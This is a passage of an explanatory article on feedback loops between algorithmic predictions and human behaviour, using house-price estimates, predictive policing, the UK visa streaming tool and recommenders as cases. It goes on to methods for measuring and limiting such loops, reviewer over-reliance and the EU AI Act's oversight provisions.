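Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million houses and found that prices rose faster the larger the algorithm's errors were, whether its estimates were too high or too low. But prices cannot fall under the model's assumptions. It assumes a permanent seller's market in which every house sells at its estimate or its real value, whichever is higher. The researchers acknowledge that it also sets no limit on what buyers can afford.

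A milder form of the objection still has some force. If sellers' behaviour turns errors into an average of $5,000 of extra price in each round, and b is 0.8, prices would settle $25,000 too high instead of drifting forever. This depends on whether people respond more to overestimates than to underestimates. Fu and colleagues fitted a single effect for both, although they could separate the two if the updates raised some estimates and lowered others. The pandemic doesn't rule out the objection either, because that disturbance came from outside the loop and not from errors in the estimates.

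### Whether reliance grows

These effects all describe how people used Zestimates in 2019. In Malik and Manzoor's model, reliance rises over time as measured error falls, and it can appear stable for many rounds before rising to 1. A value of b below 1 in one year therefore doesn't rule out a later rise to 1. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement at later updates to see whether the values 0.733 and 0.081 had grown.

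In March 2022, Zillow put the median error of its Zestimate, an algorithmic estimate of a home's value, at 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. The error is lower for listed homes at least partly because the algorithm has seen the listing price, which the owner may have chosen after looking at an earlier Zestimate. Someone who took 1.9% as the algorithm's error without that help would trust it too much.

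Reliance on the Zestimate appears to vary with circumstances. *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020), which studied 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019, also found that sale prices responded to outside shocks to the Zestimate. People relied on it more when their private information made it hard to agree on a price, which suggests that reliance would be highest for unusual homes or in uncertain times. The Philadelphia figures can't be compared with the 2019 results to find a trend, because they cover different homes and come from a different method.

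Strong influence need not be harmful. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) describes a later study, which Fu also co-wrote, that found the Zestimate made the market more efficient. The study found the greatest gains in low-income neighbourhoods, even though the estimates there are sometimes less accurate.

Fu and colleagues also note that they studied only three cities for two years, had no inside knowledge of the algorithm, and did not examine whether a high Zestimate persuades some owners to sell. If it does, the estimate affects which homes enter the data as well as their prices.

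### Forecasts and arrests in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a randomised trial of predictive policing in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from an algorithm or a police analyst, and officers didn't know which. Lum and Isaac later applied the same kind of algorithm to Oakland's drug records.

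The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. The table shows the number of arrests, with North Hollywood's figures adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

| Division | All arrests: analyst, algorithm | Arrests in boxes: analyst, algorithm | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in boxes: analyst, algorithm |
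|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016, 1,092 | 33, 61 | 14.9, 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614, 1,531 | 34, 57 | 7.0, 5.6 |
| Southwest | 2,840, 2,702 | 102, 208 | 10.3, 10.7 |

On days when the algorithm placed the boxes, arrests inside them roughly doubled, while total arrests hardly changed. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes had two to three times as many reported crimes. But at most about 8% of a division's arrests took place in the boxes, so a change in who was arrested there would barely affect the totals.

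The trial says little about long-run feedback, partly because the algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars mostly from victims' reports. The worst runaways in the simulations occurred when the department learned only from crimes its own patrols had found. Patrols may even create negative feedback here. If they deter burglars, fewer victims in the patrolled box report burglaries, and later forecasts send officers elsewhere. Crime fell by an average of 7.4% under the algorithm's maps and 3.5% under the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that several of the 2015 paper's authors, who published those crime results, had a financial stake in PredPol.

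The daily draw also hides any distortion that builds up. A crime recorded on an algorithm day stays in the police records and can influence both the algorithm's and the analyst's maps on later days. If the records gradually became more skewed, both groups of days would be affected, and comparing them could still show no difference. To detect the skew, a department would need to assign each district a single method for years, keep the districts' records separate, and track where patrols went.

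The trial also can't show whether arrests under the analysts' maps were fair, and it has no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues warn against extending the result to systems that learn from arrests or from crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue.

### Britain's visa-sorting tool

A system that learned partly from its users' decisions would be a better test of runaway feedback, and the British Home Office may have had one. From 2015 to 2020, it used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red according to risk. Managers told inspectors that they fed the tool data on known abuses, such as people breaking the conditions of their visas, and updated it with feedback from the officers who decided applications. Their account is in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a report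 by the official inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI).

Officers in Croydon were expected to decide 75 green visit applications a day but only 25 red ones, so they had about three times as long for each red one. In January and February 2017 they approved 96% of green applications, 81% of amber ones and 49% of red ones. The inspectors warned that a colour could lead officers to favour evidence that agreed with it. When the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the colour to justify them.

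According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities and automatically gave a red rating to anyone with a listed nationality. A nationality could join the list if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included refused visa applications as well as overstaying and illegal work. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued in its legal challenge that the tool was irrational because it created a feedback loop, in which refusals that the tool had encouraged could keep a nationality on the list.

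A hypothetical example shows how that could keep a nationality on the list. Suppose the list includes any nationality with more than 30 adverse events per 100 applications, and applicants from two countries are equally reliable. Under ordinary scrutiny, officers refuse 20 of every 100 applicants and another four break their visa conditions, which makes 24 events. With a red rating, officers refuse 45 and three break the conditions, which makes 48. A country already on the list therefore stays on it, and one that is off stays off, so both situations are stable equilibria. If a red rating raised refusals only from 20 to 25, the listed country would have at most 29 events and would drop off.

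The strength of the feedback depends on how many refusals the red rating itself caused, which no published document reports. It can't be worked out from the 49% approval rate for red applications, because those applications may have been weaker. To separate the two explanations, officers would have had to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the colour. The Home Office also couldn't observe whether people it refused would have kept to their visa conditions, and nobody measured how much each refusal changed a nationality's later rating.

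In a later ICIBI inspection, published in 2020, staff in Croydon put the approval rate for green applications at 99.5%, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. The inspectors were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, but less sure that they assessed every green one on its merits. The rise from 96% could mean that officers followed the colours more closely, that the ratings improved or that the mix of applicants changed.

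The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory and suspended it from 7 August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on whether it was discriminatory or whether the loop existed. The claimants' barristers, in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), call this the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision system.

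The tool's successor also uses data on some past refusals. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, describes a system that sorts visit and some student applications into complex and non-complex. Its risk profiles draw mainly on asylum claims by people who had received visas, and on refusals for false statements, false documents or undisclosed facts. Between January 2024 and June 2025 it classed 21% of visit applications as complex. The Home Office says the system doesn't make decisions, but the inspectors found that it affects how much scrutiny an application gets. Officers may find more false documents in groups they scrutinise more closely, just as police find more crime in areas they patrol more.

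The two kinds of data could have opposite effects on a group's apparent risk. More refusals for false documents would raise it, while refusing more of the group would lower it by leaving fewer people who could arrive on a visa and claim asylum. Which effect is larger depends on how the Home Office combines the data, and the profiles are secret. Data on overstaying would be a more direct check, but the Home Office leaves them out of the profiles because they are unreliable. It can't estimate how many people overstay, and it has published no exit-check data since 2020.

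### Experiments with rankings

Online platforms can measure the first link much more easily, by randomly assigning users different recommendations. Fu and colleagues cite several such field experiments. Levy (2021) found that Facebook's news feed may reduce users' exposure to news that contradicts their views. In an experiment on Spotify, Holtz and colleagues (2020) found that personalised recommendations may narrow what each person listens to while making listeners more different from one another. The next model would then learn from records that contain more information about how people differ but less about what else each of them might enjoy.

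Users don't always follow a change in the ranking. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a recommender designed to offer more varied content and found that it could reduce people's use of the platform without making what they consumed more varied. Because the recommender had little effect on the variety of what people consumed, feedback through that effect would also have been weak.

Such experiments usually don't measure the second link. If a platform trains one model on records from both groups of users, any change in the model affects both groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal it, as in Los Angeles. Measuring it would require training a separate model for each group only on that group's behaviour, over several rounds.

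### Which links each case measured

| Case | From output to behaviour | From behaviour to the next output | Over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zestimate | Measured at 0.733 for listing prices and 0.081 for sale prices | Observed, but the size is uncertain | Simulated, and checked against one outside shock over about ten months |
| Los Angeles trial | Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled | Not measured, though probably weak for crimes that victims report | Not measured |
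| Visa tool | Approval rates by colour, without the effect of the colour itself | Alleged | Not measured |
| Ranking experiments | Measured by random assignment | Usually not measured | Usually not measured |

Because b is a product, a single weak link can keep a loop stable. In Los Angeles, officers could have followed every map exactly without causing a runaway, as long as victims' reports didn't depend on where the patrols went. A strong first link is much less informative. The Zestimate has a large effect on listing prices, and the loop appears stable only because the other effects are no larger than 1. For the visa tool, neither link has been quantified, so the evidence is consistent with refusals keeping nationalities on the list for years or barely affecting it.

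## Oversight: measuring the loop and keeping it in check

The Home Office knew how often officers approved applications rated red, but not how many refusals the rating itself had caused. Most people who oversee automated decisions are in a similar position. They have records of what the system predicted and what happened afterwards, and the obvious check is to compare the two.

### Why recent accuracy can mislead

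Suppose the deployed estimate is 100 and outcomes also average 100. In the one-number rule, this fits s = 100 and b = 0, where the model has no influence and is right. It fits s = 50 and b = 0.5 equally well, and also s = 0 and b = 1, where any estimate would have come true. The accuracy report would be perfect in all three cases. More data at the same estimate wouldn't help, because the estimate has to vary to separate b from s.

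Testing a model on historical data before launch doesn't show how accurate it will be once people act on its forecasts. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) considers forecasts that traders act on. In the simplest version, the outcome is what would have happened anyway, plus b times the trade, plus noise. If nobody traded on the forecast in the historical data, those data look the same whatever b is, so they can't show how trading on the forecast will affect its accuracy.

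Tests on historical data can even favour the wrong model. Suppose that trading on a forecast moves the price against it, so b is negative, and that the market signal has a variance of 1. One model predicts the full signal and a cautious one predicts only a quarter of it. On historical data, the full model has no squared error beyond unavoidable noise, while the cautious model has an extra 0.56. At b = −1, trading on the full forecast cancels the signal, so the full model's extra error is 1, while the cautious model's is only 0.25. The cautious model has the smaller error whenever b is below −0.6.

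Negative feedback of this kind at least visibly lowers accuracy after launch, but positive feedback can make accuracy look better, as in the housing model, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

### Adding noise to the predictions

To separate b from s, someone has to change the estimate for a reason unrelated to the true value. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed adding a small random number to each prediction before it goes live. The random number has no other connection with the world, so if later predictions depend on it, the system must have feedback. The strength is the slope from regressing the next predictions on the noise:

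b ≈ covariance(noise, next prediction) / variance(noise)

With n predictions, the standard error of this estimate is

standard deviation of next predictions / (standard deviation of noise × √n)

Suppose a property site adds noise of 1% to its estimates of 10,000 homes. If the estimates vary by about 50% from home to home, the standard error of the estimated b is 0.5, which is too large to be useful. But most of that variation is predictable from each home's current estimate, so Wager and colleagues first subtract the expected next prediction. If the remainder varies by 5%, the standard error falls to 0.05, which is enough to tell a b of 0.8 from a b of 1. With half as much noise, the site would need four times as many homes for the same precision.

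The formula assumes that feedback follows a straight line and that the predictions are independent of each other. Fitting a flexible curve instead of a single slope allows for curved responses and sudden jumps. Even then, the method can't detect a constant amount that feedback adds to every prediction, because the noise reveals only differences in feedback.

The researchers tried the method on about 100,000 records from a classifier used in a search engine. Engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and wanted early warning of harmful loops. The researchers added artificial feedback to half of the records, using rules that broke the method's assumptions, and still recovered roughly the right curve. This shows that the method can detect feedback of a realistic size, but it does not show that the search engine had any feedback of its own.

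They also held the model fixed, so their regression measures feedback through the model's inputs and not through retraining. If a house-price site adds independent noise to its estimates for thousands of homes and then fits one model to all the sales, the noise largely averages out of the new model. The regression would measure the effect of a home's estimate on its own next estimate but miss most of the effect on its neighbours' estimates. To measure the effect on neighbours, the site would have to shift the estimates of whole neighbourhoods together, and n would be the number of neighbourhoods. With 200 neighbourhoods, noise of 1% and unpredictable changes of 2% in their average estimates, the standard error is 0.14, too large to tell 0.8 from 1 reliably.

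Noise also makes the predictions worse. According to Wager and colleagues, when a company uses its estimate of b to correct its predictions, the added squared error is the noise variance plus the variance of the estimated b times the average squared prediction. If the average squared prediction is 1 and there are 10,000 next predictions with a variance of 0.25, the best noise variance is 0.005 and the total added error is 0.01. Ignoring a feedback strength of 0.1 would add the same error, so the correction reduces the error only if the feedback is stronger than that.

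If the harm depends mainly on the largest error, the company can flip a coin for each prediction and add or subtract a fixed amount. Noise spread evenly between the same two limits has only a third of the variance, so the company would need three times as many predictions to measure the loop as precisely.

However, altered predictions can harm the people who receive them. Given the effect Fu and colleagues measured, noise of 1% would typically move the asking price of a $400,000 home by about $2,900. A music service that slightly reorders its songs does little harm, but a lender that adds noise to credit scores would refuse some applicants at random. The lender could add noise only in the applicant's favour, but some borrowers might then get loans they can't repay.

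### Reading b from three successive models

Hardt shows how to find b without adding any noise, from three models in a row. For a single number and a penalty of δ, the formula is

b = (1 + δ) × latest change / previous change

The run that began 120, 110, 105 had changes of −10 and −5 and no penalty, so b is 0.5. The stable signal is then 110 − 0.5 × 120 = 50, and the equilibrium is 100. The company could deploy that value without waiting for further rounds. For a list of predictions, one multiplies each item's two changes, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared earlier changes. If feedback differs between items, one can calculate a separate ratio for each.

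The formula assumes that there is no sampling error and that s and b stay constant. Hardt notes that it fails when they drift, and the error can be large in a rising market. If estimates go from 100 to 102 to 104 because houses are becoming more valuable, the formula gives b = 1, even if nobody has seen the estimates and they therefore can't have affected prices.

Sampling error causes the opposite mistake, making feedback look weaker than it is. In a loop that has settled, the changes between models are mostly random, and a chance rise is on average followed by a small fall. Applied to many such rounds together, the formula gives −(1 − b)/2. For a loop with b = 0.9, that is −0.05, which an overseer would read as almost no feedback. The method is therefore most useful just after a change much larger than the usual sampling error, such as a major update to the algorithm, and when the market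 is otherwise quiet.

### Hiding the estimate at random

A company can also hide the estimate from a randomly chosen group and compare outcomes. In the two-error illustration of reliance, the measured squared error is A + H when nobody sees the estimate and (1 − w)²(A + H) when everybody does. Reliance is therefore

w = 1 − √(error with the estimate shown / error with it hidden)

If the two errors are 0.75H and 3H, w is one half. The company also learns how inaccurate its estimates look when sellers don't follow them, which is the figure buyers and sellers need.

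Schmitt proved that if actions vary at random and the response is a straight line, ordinary regression recovers the effect, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof covers only the next outcome, not the long-run equilibrium. The response also isn't always a straight line. In financial markets, the effect of an order on the price grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order 100 times as large moves the price about ten times as far. Extending a straight line from an experiment with small orders would greatly exaggerate the effect of a large one.

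The group without estimates must not get them from another source. If a third of its sellers find a similar figure on another site and rely on it just as much, the company in the example would measure reliance at 0.42 instead of 0.5. Prices in the group can also depend on the prices of neighbouring homes whose owners did see an estimate.

Hiding a score from an official is usually easier to justify than altering it. A visa officer who doesn't see the colour rating can still read the application and decide it as usual. But hiding the score doesn't show whether refused applicants would have kept to their visa conditions. To find that out, the authority would have to admit some people it would otherwise refuse, and only in cases where a mistake does little harm. Hiding a useful estimate also hurts the sellers who would have benefited from it.

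### Confidence intervals that leave out the loop

Even an overseer who isn't interested in b needs to know how precise the model is. A 95% confidence interval is supposed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual formula counts only the sampling error in the latest data, but in a loop those data also depend on the errors of earlier models. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out the correct variance for each round. For a single number, it is

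V(next) = b²V + v

which is the same calculation that showed how feedback magnifies noise. The usual formula keeps v and leaves out b²V, the error inherited from earlier rounds. In the long run, its intervals are too narrow by a factor of √(1 − b²). An interval that should contain the right value 95% of the time contains it 91% of the time at b = 0.5, 61% at b = 0.9 and only 22% at b = 0.99.

Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market. The lender charges more when it predicts more defaults, and higher rates drive away low-risk borrowers, so the next data set contains a larger share of high-risk ones. They ran two versions 10,000 times each, one with weak feedback (b was about 0.01 near equilibrium) and one with strong feedback (b was about 0.57). The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the right value. For the current model, the right value is what that round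 would have produced with unlimited data in every round.

| Method | Weak feedback: current model | Weak feedback: stable model | Strong feedback: current model | Strong feedback: stable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain once | 94.65% | 81.98% | 95.04% | 4.43% |
| Retrain repeatedly, leave out inherited error | 94.78% | 95.23% | 88.77% | 92.11% |
| Retrain repeatedly, count inherited error | 94.78% | 95.24% | 94.67% | 96.60% |

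The 88.77% figure is close to the 89% that the single-number formula gives at b = 0.57. Coverage of the stable model is higher because the researchers widened those intervals to allow for the change that further retraining would bring. The 4.43% figure applies to an analyst who retrains once and treats the result as final. The interval describes the first retrained model correctly, but under strong feedback the stable model differs from that model.

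In two other simulations, b was about 0.13 for one based on school data and about 0.07 for one in which a small language model learned when to use a slower way of answering. In both, leaving out the inherited error made almost no difference. An overseer can't know in advance which case applies, so Gao and colleagues also give a way to estimate b. The company deploys slightly altered versions alongside the main model, one for each parameter, and compares the data they produce. The alterations must be small, but large enough that sampling error doesn't hide their effect. This is practical for a model with four parameters but not for a large neural network. Even a correct interval only shows where the stable model is, and that model may be wrong about the world.

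### How much independent data is enough

Independent outcomes can change the loop as well as measure it, provided that they affect the accuracy figure people see. Return to the two-error illustration, and suppose that in a share q of the recorded sales nobody saw an estimate. If the company publishes one average error for all sales, it is

(A + H)[(1 − q)(1 − w)² + q]

and people set their next reliance to

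w(next) = 1/(1 + r[(1 − q)(1 − w)² + q])

The table gives the result for the algorithm with r = 3, which ran away to total reliance when no sales were independent. The last two columns show the error variance of prices as a multiple of H.

| Share of independent sales | Reliance settles at | Error variance, estimate shown | Error variance, all sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
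| 5% | 0.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Any share above zero prevents total reliance, because the independent sales keep the measured error above zero even if every other home sells at its estimate. A share of 1% barely helps, but at 20%, reliance settles near 0.41, and prices are almost as accurate as they would be at the correct weight of one third. Above 40%, people would rely on the algorithm too little, because the error measured on independent sales includes the sellers' own mistakes. Larger shares also leave more sellers without an estimate, which is why the last column is lowest at about 20%.

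This result assumes that people follow the published error exactly, and it depends on r, which the company doesn't know before it has independent data, so it isn't a general rule for the size of an audit. The result can also depend on where reliance starts. With the less accurate algorithm (r = 5) and 1% of sales independent, reliance settles at 0.27 if it starts from zero but at 0.93 if it starts from 1. With 5% independent, it settles at 0.26 from either starting point. An audit large enough to prevent a runaway may therefore be too small to reverse one.

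The share matters this much only because the company mixes the two kinds of sales in one average. If it published the error on independent sales separately, and subtracted H, people could use the correct weight whatever the share was. The company would then need only enough independent sales to estimate that error precisely. With normally distributed errors, 200 independent sales are enough to estimate the error variance to within about 10%, and 20,000 to within about 1%, regardless of how many other homes sell.

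### What each remedy alters

Independent data also weakens the feedback in retraining. If a share q of the training data is independent, b falls to (1 − q)b, so a loop with b = 1.1 becomes stable once q is above about 9%.

| Remedy | What it alters | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | The feedback strength, and the error people see | The independent records have a flaw of their own, as when one district's residents report less crime |
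| Exploration | The variety of cases in the data | The system misrecords the results of its experiments |
| Damped updates | The size of each step | b is above 1 |
| Limits on reliance | The weight w | The algorithm is much more accurate than the people using it |
| Slower retraining | The number of rounds in a year | People go on adjusting between rounds |
| Withdrawal | The influence of future estimates | Old records remain in use, or people have lost the skill to do without the system |

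Showing random items helped the simulated recommender because clicks on them accurately recorded what users wanted, but assigning random exercises hardly helped the simulated tutor, which kept marking correct answers as wrong.

Damping steadies a loop that overshoots, but when b is above 1, smaller steps only delay the runaway. Even when damping works, it is slow. In the strong-feedback market, Gao and colleagues found that small steps along the slope of the loss took 39 rounds, about twice as many as full retraining, but gave narrower intervals for the final model. A penalty like Hardt's can stop a runaway, but only in ranking systems.

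A property site might limit reliance by asking owners for their own valuation before it shows the estimate. If this keeps w at or below 0.5, it prevents the runaway when r = 3. But if the algorithm's error variance, A, is only a quarter of the seller's, H, the correct weight is 0.8, and the limit raises the error variance of prices from 0.20H to 0.31H. The company would need to know A to choose a sensible limit.

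Retraining less often doesn't change b if people respond fully to each model straight away. At b = 1.1, an error still doubles in about seven rounds, which is seven weeks with weekly retraining and seven years with annual retraining. The longer interval gives more time to notice the problem, and a year's data contain less sampling error than a week's. But it also makes a stable loop slower to correct its mistakes. And if people take months to adjust to a new model, a company that waits longer will train on a fuller response, so b in each round will be higher.

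Withdrawal stops new estimates from influencing anyone, but it doesn't undo the effects of the old ones. If the company later trains a replacement on records from the period of high reliance, the replacement starts with the errors in those records. And if sellers' own errors have grown while they depended on the estimates, prices will be less accurate after withdrawal than they were before the launch.

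### Reviewers inside the loop

Many organisations ask a person to check the system's output. If that person's decisions enter the accuracy report or the training data, the reviewer is part of the loop, and the errors they miss can make the algorithm look better than it is or teach the next model the same mistakes. In an invented example, an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who judges each case without seeing the algorithm's answer would catch 80 of the mistakes, but one who sees the answer first would catch only 40. The second reviewer would report an error rate of 4% instead of the true 10%, and 60 wrong answers would go into the next training set labelled as correct.

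In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect evidence that review often works this way. In the studies they cite, people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own, and long use of automation makes them less vigilant. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves) have assumed that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code that passes its tests is correct. Others stop reading the requests they approve because there are so many. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers then train later models on this weakened feedback. Theirs is a position paper without a new experiment, and it doesn't estimate how strong that loop is.

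Few trials could detect such a change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. The paper also separates several effects that cannot be seen in a single average.

| Decision-maker | Correct decisions |
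|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 80% |
| Uses the tool for the first time | 88% |
| Has used the tool for months | 84% |
| Has used the tool for months and then loses it | 74% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points. The habituation effect, the difference between long use and first use, is a loss of 4. The global effect of adopting the tool is the sum of the two, a gain of 4. The skilling effect, the difference between people who have lost the tool and people who never had it, is a loss of 6. A trial that switched the tool off for some decisions by experienced users would show a gain of 10 points (84% with the tool, 74% without), more than twice the true benefit of adopting it.

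To measure all the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. They compared this design with simpler ones using derivations and simulations, and didn't measure habituation in real users. They do mention a field experiment by Imai and colleagues (2023) with a judge who decided whether to release defendants before trial. It found no sign that having a tool for one case affected the judge's later decisions, but Imai and colleagues warned that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect. The proposed trials keep the algorithm fixed, so they would measure how people adapt to a tool but not how the tool learns from them.

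Reviewers may also influence each other. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly solved a task alone, accepted an AI answer unchecked, or checked it. People learned how good the AI was mainly by checking, so those who stopped checking lost their best evidence that they should start again. Biswas scored overreliance by how often people accepted answers unchecked and how wrong those answers were. With a poor AI system and hard tasks, the score was about 0.30 when people learned from others' experience. It rose to about 0.51 when seeing others accept answers unchecked also made doing so more attractive.

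A simplified version of the model has a tipping point. With one choice of settings, the share of people who accept answers unchecked settles at either 7% or 93%, depending on whether it starts below or above one half. In the full simulation, where people differed from each other, the share rose gradually and didn't depend on the starting point in this way. Making other people's checking visible reversed the rise, as did weakening the influence of unchecked use. The model used no human data, so it shows that such a cascade is possible but not that it occurs in any workplace.

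Reviewers can supply independent data if they record a judgement before they see the algorithm's answer, at least for a random sample of cases. The sample has to be random because the cases that staff choose to send for review are unlikely to be typical. Comparing these first judgements with the final decisions also shows how much the algorithm influences people's decisions. The method takes extra time, and the judgements may be unreliable if reviewers share the algorithm's biases or have lost some of their skill.

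### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, and they must take appropriate measures against any such loop. It is less clear whether this covers a model that stays fixed in use but whose provider refits it every few months.

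The same article requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but not to measure that accuracy on outcomes the system didn't influence. A provider could therefore report that error had fallen even if the drop came entirely from people following the system's estimates.

As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and override or disregard it. They add that such rules rarely consider whether people can realistically do all this at each decision. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers accept a wrong answer, or to have reviewers judge a case before they see the output.

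Once a system is on the market, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). The duty excludes sensitive operational data from police forces, which may include the patrol records needed to detect a policing loop. None of the three articles requires a provider to estimate b or reliance, to keep a randomised holdout, or to include inherited error in its confidence intervals.

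An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left Articles 14 and 15 unchanged (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). However, for AI in some regulated products, the European Commission can now limit these and other requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Under the amended Article 72, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, instead of adopting a binding template.

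Another new provision, Article 4a, lets more companies and authorities process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. It specifically mentions cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Such data could help an authority find out whether a loop was harming one group. But the provision applies only under strict conditions and states that it creates no duty to look for such bias.

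Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Sources disagree about when the monitoring duty in Article 72 starts. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists it as applying to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. Even if that is correct, the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply to these products until 2028.

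The Act also covers only some of the loops that researchers have studied. Annex III includes tools for assessing visa applications, scoring people's credit and evaluating pupils, but not tools for estimating house prices or recommending music. Forecasts of where burglaries will happen, as opposed to who will commit them, also seem to fall outside it.

Technical standards could still specify what providers have to measure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites their late preparation as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
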